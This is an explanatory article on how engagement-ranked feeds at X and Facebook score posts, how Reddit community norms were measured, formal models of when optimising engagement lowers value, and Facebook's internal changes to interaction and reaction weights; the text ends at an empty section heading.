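# Engagement optimisation in recommender systems and the erosion of community norms

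## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what limits communities set

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large stock to show a particular person, and in what order. On a social platform such as Facebook or X (formerly Twitter), it fills the feed, the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. The large platforms mainly use engagement-based ranking. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. A model estimates how likely a given user is to react to a given post in each of these ways, and the posts with the highest estimates go to the top. The usual point of comparison is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

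On the same platforms, companies ban some content outright, groups of users write rules for their own part of a site, and members hold unwritten expectations about conduct. Critics of engagement-based ranking argue that it erodes these limits because it favours posts that provoke a reaction, whether or not a community wants them. Judging that claim requires knowing how the ranking works and where, if anywhere, these limits affect it.

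### The path of a post

X's "For You" feed is a useful example because the company has published much of the code. According to documentation X released in May 2026, when a user opens the app, the software first gathers recent posts by accounts the user follows. It also searches posts by everyone else, using a model that turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Before ranking the posts, the software removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

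The remaining posts go to the ranking model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current chatbots) adapted from the Grok model. It takes in the user's engagement history and one candidate post, and estimates the probability of each of the fifteen actions listed in the May documentation. Most are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post or following its author, but the list also includes muting, blocking, reporting and marking a post "not interested". X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", so engineers no longer specify what makes a post relevant. The model learns this from how people responded to earlier posts.

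A formula then turns the separate predictions into one number. Such a formula is a value model, and X's has the standard form:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The company sets the weight given to each probability the model learns. X's weights have been public since 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, puts the weight of a like at 0.5, a reply at 5 and a report at −234, with copying the post's link weighted at 40 times a like. By August the model was making about sixty predictions per post. The example below uses four of them, with invented probabilities, to show how the sum behaves.

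| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: adds | Post B: probability | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| Score | | | 0.097 | | 0.170 |

Post B scores much higher, although this viewer is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. The difference comes almost entirely from the reply term.

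As the walk-through explains, the weights in X's formula apply to the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a particular post, not to counts of likes or reports. Reports are so rare that their term needs a very large weight to have any influence. After X published the weights, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

After computing the sum, the software makes several adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The software can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place to give it a chance of being noticed, and a later pass spreads out similar posts. Fifty posts remain at this point. Final visibility checks remove some of them, and the user gets 35.

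The user then engages with the post or scrolls past it. The system records either response in the engagement history it uses for its next predictions, and the model is also trained on such records. This feedback loop can miss posts that people would have liked, because a post that is never shown to anyone collects no reactions for the model to learn from.

Facebook's feed works similarly. According to Meta's description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system starts with posts from the user's friends, pages and groups. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, and other models then make the detailed predictions behind a "relevance score". These include how likely the user is to scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or follow a link out of Facebook, and how long they will then stay away. Some inputs are very specific, such as how often the user has scrolled quickly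 past the same friend's posts in the past seven days. The description does not give the weights of these predictions and inputs.

Published weights show only how a feed was ranked at the time of release. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter had already altered the file once since releasing its code in 2023. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, written before the August 2026 release, doubted that publishing part of the code would clarify much, because Grok's role in the ranking remained obscure. That doubt is still partly justified. Anyone can now check that a reply carries ten times the weight of a like, but the trained model that X packaged with its May code is a miniature, and the weights alone do not show which posts the full model expects people to reply to.

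### What the score stands in for

Meta writes that its system orders posts by what a user will find "most valuable and relevant". Later on the same page, it writes that the prediction models help to select content "you're most likely to engage with". Engagement is different from value but serves as a proxy for it, which is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what somebody wants. The system needs a proxy because nobody can record value directly, while a server can easily record clicks.

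Proxies for interest are often good. People tend to reply to posts that interest them, so replies are decent evidence of interest while nobody ranks by them. But a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Once replies lift a post up the feed, the top posts are the ones that are best at drawing replies, for whatever reason, and authors have cause to write posts that people find hard to ignore. We can't tell from Goodhart's law how fast or how far the measure will decay, so the question needs evidence from real feeds.

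Companies know that their proxies are imperfect and keep revising them. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will spend on a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. Reading time may well be a better proxy than likes, but Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim or a drawn-out story can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation. It also notes that X has not disclosed how much weight the new models carry relative to likes and replies. Facebook infers interests from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes new controls, introduced the same month, that let users type what they want more or less of, which a language model then feeds into the ranking. This adds users'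 stated preferences to those inferred from their behaviour.

Both kinds of signal come from the individual viewer. A community may want something else, and most of the evidence on what communities want comes from Reddit.

### Policies, rules and norms

Reddit consists of more than a million communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic and volunteer moderators. The company's content policy covers the whole site, and each subreddit can add written rules, which its moderators enforce by removing posts and comments. Norms also constrain members. These are expectations about conduct that members learn by watching what others post and how people respond. The boundary between rules and norms is loose, since moderators sometimes enforce an expectation long before anyone writes it down. An earlier survey, cited in the largest study of the subject, found that about half of all subreddits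 had no written rules.

In that study, *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) worked out the norms from what moderators deleted. For ten months from May 2016, they recorded public comments as they were posted, then checked a day later whether a moderator had removed each one. They discarded automated notices and replies to removed comments, and kept only English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 removals. This left 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 subreddits.

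Deletion records don't show how a community would have treated comments posted elsewhere, so the researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number that its moderators had left up. They then ran all 100 classifiers over all 2.8 million comments to predict whether each comment would have stayed up in each subreddit. The researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions, sorted the comments by topic, and had three people read samples and name the norm that the comments in each topic broke.

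They found eight norms that nearly every subreddit shared, meaning that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted that violations would be removed. These "macro" norms forbid personal attacks, racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, pornographic links, and abuse or criticism of the moderators. Another 21 "meso" norms held only in clusters of subreddits. A group of 22 that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians removes jokes and personal reactions. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants counted as a violation in one small cluster but not across the site. The last 15, the "micro" norms, belonged to single communities. For example, r/askscience removes theories that people half remember from high school, and r/AskReddit removes comments that cite Wikipedia, although no written rule there forbids it. Some local norms look perverse to outsiders. Several communities delete comments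 that only say thank you, probably because they are of no use to anyone except the person thanked.

The counts are less reliable than the general picture. The classifiers had an average F1 score of 71.4%, a measure that combines the share of removals a model catches with the share of its predicted removals that are correct, so a "shared" norm reflects agreement among 100 fallible models rather than 100 teams of moderators. The readers could not name any norm for 32 of the 100 topics. A supposed rule against excessive hedging, in a cluster of 43 subreddits that includes both r/aww and r/socialism, may well be an artefact. The method also cannot detect a norm that nobody breaks, because it relies on deletions. These limits do not threaten the main result, which is that communities on one site, under one company policy, remove very different things.

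Another difficulty is that deletions reflect what moderators want. For *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users, including ordinary members as well as moderators, about 2,151 subreddits. They used nine values, condensed from a list of 29 that they had drawn from users' own descriptions. Quality of content ranked first on average. Safety, meaning the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour, ranked in the middle on average, but 171 communities ranked it first and 176 ranked it last. Respondents could name at most three subreddits each, which left fewer than four answers per community on average, so any one small community's ranking is rough. Members of the same community disagreed far more about how safe it currently was than about its other qualities. Moderators cared more about safety than ordinary members did, and much less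 about giving members a say in decisions. "The community's norms" is therefore a simplification even within one subreddit, and a platform that wanted to rank by them would have to decide whose version to use.

### Where the limits enter the ranking

Platforms apply their content policies at several points in the pipeline. Facebook excludes posts flagged for breaking its Community Standards before ranking begins, and it uses "integrity processes" to reduce the spread of what it calls problematic content. Meta says more generally that it removes or ranks lower any content its models predict is objectionable under its standards. Demotion, which lowers a post's score without removing it, lets a platform handle borderline content that is allowed but close to breaking the rules. X runs its main policy check at the end, after scoring, when a filter removes spam, violence and gore.

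Both companies apply stricter rules to posts shown to people who are not connected to the author. Posts that Facebook recommends from outside a user's connections must satisfy a second set of Recommendation Guidelines, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. On X, the walk-through found 26 visibility checks that apply only when the viewer does not follow the author. A post can therefore reach followers but be hidden from everyone else, which is one source of complaints about "shadowbanning", the quiet restriction of an account's reach. X is testing a tool that lets people see whether this has happened to their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*).

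A community's written rules have less influence on the feed. Moderators enforce them by removing posts, either by hand or with a simple bot. Removal takes a post out of the pool the feed draws from, but it often happens late. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that moderators catch most violations within 24 hours, but a feed that ingests posts as people publish them can show them to an audience much sooner.

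Unwritten local norms appear to play no part in ranking. Meta's *Facebook Groups Feed AI system* describes posts from groups as ordered by prediction too, but none of the predictions Meta lists for the main feed concerns a group's own standards, and neither does any prediction or filter in X's May documentation. This is an inference from published lists, and platforms may use signals they do not list. Norms come closest to affecting ranking through the negative terms in the value model. A regular on r/AskHistorians who dislikes jokes might mark one "not interested" if it turned up in a feed like X's, and the model would learn to show that person fewer. But it would learn nothing about the forum, so someone who had never heard of the rule would still be shown the jokes.

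A post that breaks only a local norm can therefore rise in the feed because it is predicted to draw replies, and nothing in the formula holds it back. Critics say that ranking "routes around" a community's limits, but the published code supports, at most, the claim that selection favours whatever those limits fail to catch. Nothing in the code suggests that the system represents the community's norms, and a system that doesn't represent them could hardly intend to evade them.

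The 100 Reddit classifiers learned norms moderately well from the text of comments alone, using software that was simple even in 2018, so it isn't obvious that norms are too subtle for a machine to learn. A lack of data may be the harder obstacle. The researchers found removed comments in 41,097 subreddits but collected fewer than ten in most of them.

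## Why selecting on engagement can lower value

Even if a feed ignores a community's norms, ranking by predicted engagement can serve members well enough when the posts that draw the most reactions are also the ones they value most. It can harm the community when people react for other reasons. Economists and computer scientists have used simplified models to work out the consequences and identify when engagement is a good or bad guide to what members value. These models can't establish what happens on Facebook or X.

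### Usefulness and provocation

Suppose each post has a usefulness score, V, and a provocation score, P. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with about two-thirds of posts within one unit of zero. The scores are independent, so knowing how useful a post is doesn't help predict how provocative it is. People react to both qualities, so let engagement be E = V + P. The feed shows only the top 1% of posts by E.

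These posts have an average usefulness of about 1.9, so selecting on engagement does favour useful posts, though selecting on V directly would give 2.7. It favours provocative posts equally. Because V and P vary by the same amount, each accounts on average for half of a high score, so the selected posts also have an average provocation of about 1.9.

Suppose provocation harms the community, because quarrels make work for moderators and drive quieter members out of the discussion. Let the value of a post to the community be V − 1.5P. A post with engagement E then has an expected value of 0.5E − 0.75E, or −0.25E. The community would do better with posts chosen at random, and the result gets worse as the feed becomes more selective.

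| Posts selected by engagement | Average usefulness | Average usefulness if selected on V directly | Community value, costly provocation (V − 1.5P) | Community value, mild provocation (V − 0.2P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 2.7 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 3.4 | −1.2 | 1.9 |

The last column shows the opposite case, in which provocation does little harm, so engagement remains a good guide to value and selecting harder on it helps. The ranking is the same in both cases, and it includes no variable for provocation or the community's norms.

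If usefulness and provocation vary equally, community value falls as engagement rises once each unit of provocation does more than one unit of harm. If provocation varies more than usefulness, less harm is enough. In general, if each unit of provocation does c units of harm and provocation varies σ times as widely as usefulness, value falls as engagement rises whenever cσ² is greater than 1. If provocation varies twice as widely, any c above 0.25 is enough, because provocation then largely determines which posts rank highest.

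A correlation between V and P leaves the −0.25E unchanged, as long as the two have equal spreads and remain jointly normal. The shape of the distributions matters more than whether V and P are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often the measure is very wrong. In the example the error is P, and because extreme values of a normal variable are rare, harder selection always brings more useful posts. If the error has a long tail, the highest scores can belong mainly to posts with extreme levels of P. Further selection then becomes useless for the true goal, or even harmful to it.

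Independence matters again when the distributions are not normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and optimising the measure drives the goal towards zero. All these calculations assume a fixed stock of posts, but authors who compete for engagement would change it.

### Users who scroll longer than they want

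In the example, provocative posts draw reactions from readers but harm the community. A platform that relies on engagement can also misjudge what a reader wants, even if its only aim is to please that reader. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

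They model a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive "system 1" reacts to the current item, and if the item appeals, the user goes straight on to the next. Only when it doesn't appeal can the deliberate "system 2" decide whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The content has three properties:

- v, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested
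- q, its "span", the probability after each item that system 2 wants more
- p, its "moreishness", the probability that an item hooks system 1

W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. A session has two phases. System 2 first enjoys an average of 1/(1 − q) items, gaining v − W from each. Then it has had enough, but system 1 keeps the user for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the phases gives

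Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness lowers the user's utility and lengthens the session. With illustrative values of v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user who faces no temptation (p = 0) reads five items and gets a utility of 5. At p = 0.75, the user reads eight items and utility drops to 2. At p = 5/6, the user reads ten items and gets a utility of 0. Beyond that point utility is negative, so system 2, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. As moreishness increased, a platform that tracks session length would see steady improvement until the user abruptly left.

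The platform could also have lengthened sessions to eight items by raising q to 0.875 with no moreishness, and the user's utility would then have been 8. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from it which change it has made.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best available, one of two things must be true. Either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span but less value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. They also prove a result in favour of engagement. If no content has moreishness above α, and the value of all content lies within β of some level v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

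2β × (session length at the user's optimum) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

This approaches zero as α and β do. A platform whose items are about equally valuable and not very tempting can therefore safely select them by engagement.

The model assumes that every item comes from the same unchanging mix, that habits do not form, and that users correctly foresee what a visit will be worth to them. It also defines utility by what the deliberate self prefers, which someone who enjoys an aimless evening of videos might dispute. But if content becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish, the model implies that some moreishness is best for the user, and that engagement and utility rise together before they diverge.

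### Items that a few people love

Engagement can be a poor guide to value even for users with perfect self-control, because a click counts the same whether the user mildly likes an item or loves it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) isolates this problem in a model with no harmful content.

In the researchers' model, a platform offers two items on each visit, and the user picks one or neither. "Popular" items appeal moderately to everyone. "Niche" items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of users and slightly repel the rest, so their average value across all users is zero. Engagement is the number of visits on which the user picks something, with later visits counting for less. The researchers prove that if niche fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing a niche item to anyone.

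The paper's numerical example shows why. When both items are popular, the user picks one on about 84% of visits. Showing niche items to a fan who always picks them could raise that rate by at most 16 percentage points, however much the fan enjoys them. But testing niche items on everyone else loses some clicks.

The researchers then consider a different policy, which shows one item of each type until a user's choices suggest they are not a fan. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning each visit counts 1% less than the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a platform that values only the current visit, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise average utility by 29.3%.

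The 53% figure comes from a limiting case in which fans become vanishingly rare while their enjoyment grows without bound. Their gains account for all of the average increase, and the formulas imply that everyone else is slightly worse off while the platform tests them. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less extreme distributions and a platform that knew nothing about its users in advance. The conflict persisted when few enough people were strongly enthusiastic. Their result therefore supports occasional experiments with niche posts more firmly than it supports any particular estimate of the lost value.

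### What the objective leaves out

Neither of these models includes a community, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) includes one in an example that illustrates a more general theorem. In the example, the designer of a recommender wants to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these four quantities can add up to no more than 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

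Suppose the feed starts as chronological, with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The system's objective measures only revenue and engagement quality. As the system shifts resources towards them, the total rises until it reaches 20, with all four scores at 5. The objective still rewards further shifts, however. If no score can fall below zero, the process ends with the measured pair at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The objective's score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, but the total rises with it only during the first part of the process.

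According to the theorem, optimising any fixed objective that omits something the designer cares about will eventually push total value below any given level, if several conditions hold. Value must rise with each attribute, and resources must be limited, so that past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. In the calculation above, the omitted attribute cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

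Real feeds seem to meet the omission condition, since the predictions that Meta and X list include none about a group's own standards. The assumption of an unavoidable trade-off is less secure, because a feed with room for improvement might raise revenue and well-being together for a long time. Platforms also revise their objectives, which is one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. They show that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the designer picks the attributes that currently matter most each time, and if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. But a designer who never measures community well-being can't know when it has become the most important attribute.

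The loss in the theorem falls on the party who set the objective, and in the example that party cares about the community. If a company doesn't care about the community, its objective leaves out nothing the company wants, and the misalignment is with the community's members instead.

### How much steering users can do

Users could in principle correct the recommender by skipping what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculated how much foresight this takes. In this model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs produce longer sessions, so the platform recommends more of them unless the user sometimes refuses to listen.

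Refusing costs the user some enjoyment now in exchange for better recommendations later. When other users' tastes weigh heavily enough on the platform's choices, the sacrifice pays only if the user looks ahead by more than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

interactions, where r is the reward from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the user must look more than five interactions ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, the figure is 20. People therefore need the most foresight when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. Those who lack it give in and, as Shirali puts it, end up aligned to the algorithm's objective.

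It helps to give users a small, deliberately tiresome way to signal disinterest, such as a button that does nothing else. Suppose the singer's songs hold the user's attention for twice as long as calm music, and pressing the button lowers the user's utility by 1. The threshold in the first case falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because the user can listen to some of the songs while telling the platform not to recommend more. X's "not interested" option and the typed requests Facebook introduced in 2026 are roughly signals of this kind.

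Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the platform correctly infers their strategies, so real steering is probably harder. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop of experts from industry and academia and concluded that few users use controls over their feeds, although the choices of those who do agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Even a user who steers successfully improves only their own feed, so a member who skips a flame war doesn't stop the platform from showing it to others.

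### What retention shows

Defenders of engagement-based ranking can reply that if ranked feeds mostly gave users things they regretted, we would expect users to leave. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that this kind of ranking increases retention, meaning how reliably users return to a platform. In experiments against chronological feeds, the long-run gain is typically between 1% and 9% in daily active users and between 10% and 99% in time spent. These ranges are wide, but even 1% is a lot of people on a platform the size of Facebook.

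Retention is better evidence of welfare than clicks or session length, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a similar measure. They suggest that platforms watch for changes that lengthen sessions but reduce the number of people who visit, since that pattern suggests moreish content. Engagement-based ranking generally increases both visitors and time spent, which is evidence against the idea that it works mainly by trapping people who would rather leave.

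The inference has limits even for a single user. In the numerical example above, people keep returning until their utility reaches zero, so returning shows only that a visit is worth at least as much as the alternative. A rise in the number of returning users is more informative because it suggests that the feed has become worth opening for people who were close to leaving, but it reveals little about people who would have stayed anyway. The inference also assumes that the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. If a notification or habit triggers the visit instead, retention has the same flaw as session length.

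Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms can retain more users by also using signals of quality and asking users which items they want to see than by ranking on engagement alone. They also found that ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or well-being by much. This finding gives little support to claims of large harm or benefit to individuals, though it may partly reflect how hard such attitudes are to shift or measure.

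People may also keep using a product that they would prefer nobody had. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that used real payments to measure how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms made users better off. The result turned negative when the estimate included the harm that a popular platform does to people who stay off it. Large shares of active users would have preferred each platform not to exist. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, participants without accounts would have paid $67 to have others deactivate TikTok and $39 to have them deactivate Instagram. Staying is reasonable for each person as long as the others stay, so a platform can retain most of its users and still leave people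 worse off overall. The study valued whole platforms and did not compare ranking methods.

Retention figures can similarly fail to show harm to a community. In the first example, if usefulness alone brings readers back, selecting the top 1% by engagement raises usefulness to each reader by 1.9 while lowering value to the community by 0.9. A reader who enjoys a heated thread returns the next day. The moderator who cleans it up may return too, as may a member who has stopped posting in that community but still opens the app for other groups. A count of daily users would record all three as retained.

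The design of the experiments can also hide the harm. Platforms usually test a ranking by giving it to some users but not others and comparing the two groups. Both groups take part in the same communities, so if the new ranking causes more quarrels in a discussion, both see them, and any resulting fall in retention largely cancels out of the comparison. To detect it, a platform would have to switch whole communities from one ranking to another and compare how those communities fared.

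## How Facebook's interaction weights changed what was shown

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave a substantial comment thirty times the weight of a like. Its staff spent the next three years studying the effects. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed their notes to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress, and news organisations then obtained them. The notes record in unusual detail how Facebook chose the weights, found out what content they favoured and revised them.

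### A metric built in a month

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, quotes a data scientist who later wrote that the company's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the new metric would strengthen ties between friends and family, and cited research that watching passively was worse for well-being than interacting. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal memos and training videos also give a commercial reason, the fear that people who had stopped interacting would eventually leave.

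Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, published by CNN, describes a December 2017 note in which Facebook staff explained how they had set the weights in just over a month. The staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many put little value on having a post reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

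Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. A comment's weight therefore partly reflected how much it encouraged people to post again, which is different from how valuable it was to people reading the thread. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a non-profit research group, told Metz that the research looked limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

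The table gives the main weights for the first half of 2018 and applies them to two invented posts.

| Interaction | Points each | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes: 200 | 20 likes: 20 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 | 0 | 10 angry reactions: 50 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 0 | 10 comments: 300 |
| Total | | 200 | 370 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so "You should be ashamed of this" qualified but "Congratulations!" did not. The press accounts differ on one weight, the points for accepting an event invitation, which Metz reports as 15 and Hagey and Horwitz report as 30.

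Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people involved were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If strangers supplied all the interactions on Post B, it would score 111, below the 200 that Post A's likes would score at full weight. But the multiplier is the same for a quarrel as for a friendly conversation between people who know each other equally well. If strangers also supplied the likes on Post A, it would score 60 and Post B would still be ahead.

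To rank posts before anyone had reacted to them, Facebook applied the weights to predicted probabilities, as X does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs the formula from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions. In this reconstruction, a post's score is the weighted sum of those probabilities, multiplied by the viewer's closeness to the author. With the 2018 weights, a 1% chance that the viewer would write a significant comment added as much as a 30% chance of a like. The Institute reads the closeness term as an attempt to resist ranking by engagement alone. It argues that if people reacted more to friends than to publishers, the model would learn this by itself, so boosting friends by hand makes sense only if it serves some longer-term satisfaction that the model can't measure.

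A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the company had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. She also said the company had tested the new scale at three strengths before launch.

### What the change did to the feed

MSI did much of what Facebook's managers had hoped. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz describes a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. The two accounts may refer to different periods or measures.

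The gains were uneven and did not last everywhere. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was using MSI alongside more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse, which was not apparent from the activity figures. However, one memo reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supports part of the original reasoning. Hagey and Horwitz judge that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares was greater than this benefit.

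*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), a study from outside the company, used a statistical model of trends over time to estimate how three large ranking changes affected what users saw. It estimates that the 2018 update changed the mix of posts in feeds the most, filtering out a lot of non-political material that had drawn little engagement from Pages, the accounts that publishers and other organisations use. In the researchers' interpretation, political posts from Pages probably survived because they start arguments, which generate the interactions that MSI counted.

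In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This suggests that someone trying to attract clicks had little reason to avoid negative comments, though it doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could cause both. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they were posting more divisive material because of the ranking change.

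None of the reported terms measured whether a comment was friendly or followed the rules of the group where it appeared. In September 2020 Facebook staff announced plans to stop counting some "bad interactions", including deleted comments. Until then, it seems, a moderator could remove an abusive comment but its points would stay in the metric. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists another internal note about excluding bullying comments.

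### Angry reactions

Facebook let users respond to posts with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as well as "like". *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that from 2017 each of these reactions counted as much as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed that a post had made a stronger impression. It told the public only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry button on things they disliked, but doing so led the ranking system to show them more of the same.

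In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, toxic political content and anti-vaccine posts. Proposals to reduce the weight of some reactions circulated from July that year, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to apply them worldwide. Some employees were uneasy about valuing one emotion above another. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

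| Period | Like | Love, sad | Haha, wow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From later in 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| During 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At four points per reaction and one per like, angry reactions would have been worth about 1.7 billion points, compared with 44 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. The weight given to angry reactions could therefore matter only on posts where they were concentrated, which is why the 2019 finding was important.

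Merrill and Oremus write that Facebook had "systematically amped up some of the worst of its platform" for three years, but this is the newspaper's inference. The 2019 research describes which posts attract anger. A positive weight must have raised those posts' scores to some extent, but the finding does not show how much exposure they gained. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline gives the impression that Facebook singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. Techdirt's own version wrongly applies the 2018 reduction to anger alone.

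Facebook's removal of the angry weight is better evidence. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all. However, they don't report the size of the reductions, and Facebook planned other revisions at about the same time. One was to stop counting single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had been worth 15 likes. Unless the company tested the angry weight separately, the reductions can't all be attributed to its removal.

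Facebook had several reasons for the revision, including research that found people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. A July 2020 planning document records that staff consulted the communications department about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Public relations evidently influenced the choice of number, but the consultation doesn't show why Facebook wanted to lower the weight.

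Facebook could also limit harmful posts without changing the weights by demoting them, and in April 2019 it began demoting content that attracted disproportionate anger. But a data scientist discovered that year that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few reached as much as a billion. Facebook usually halved the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, so a post that scored a billion would keep half a billion, and it would take about 22 halvings to bring it down to the average. One employee described it as a "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

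A penalty that cuts scores by a fixed proportion is least effective on the posts that the value model scores highest, because their scores could still be high after the cut. The documents don't show how many of those posts were harmful.

### Reshares and the people further down the chain

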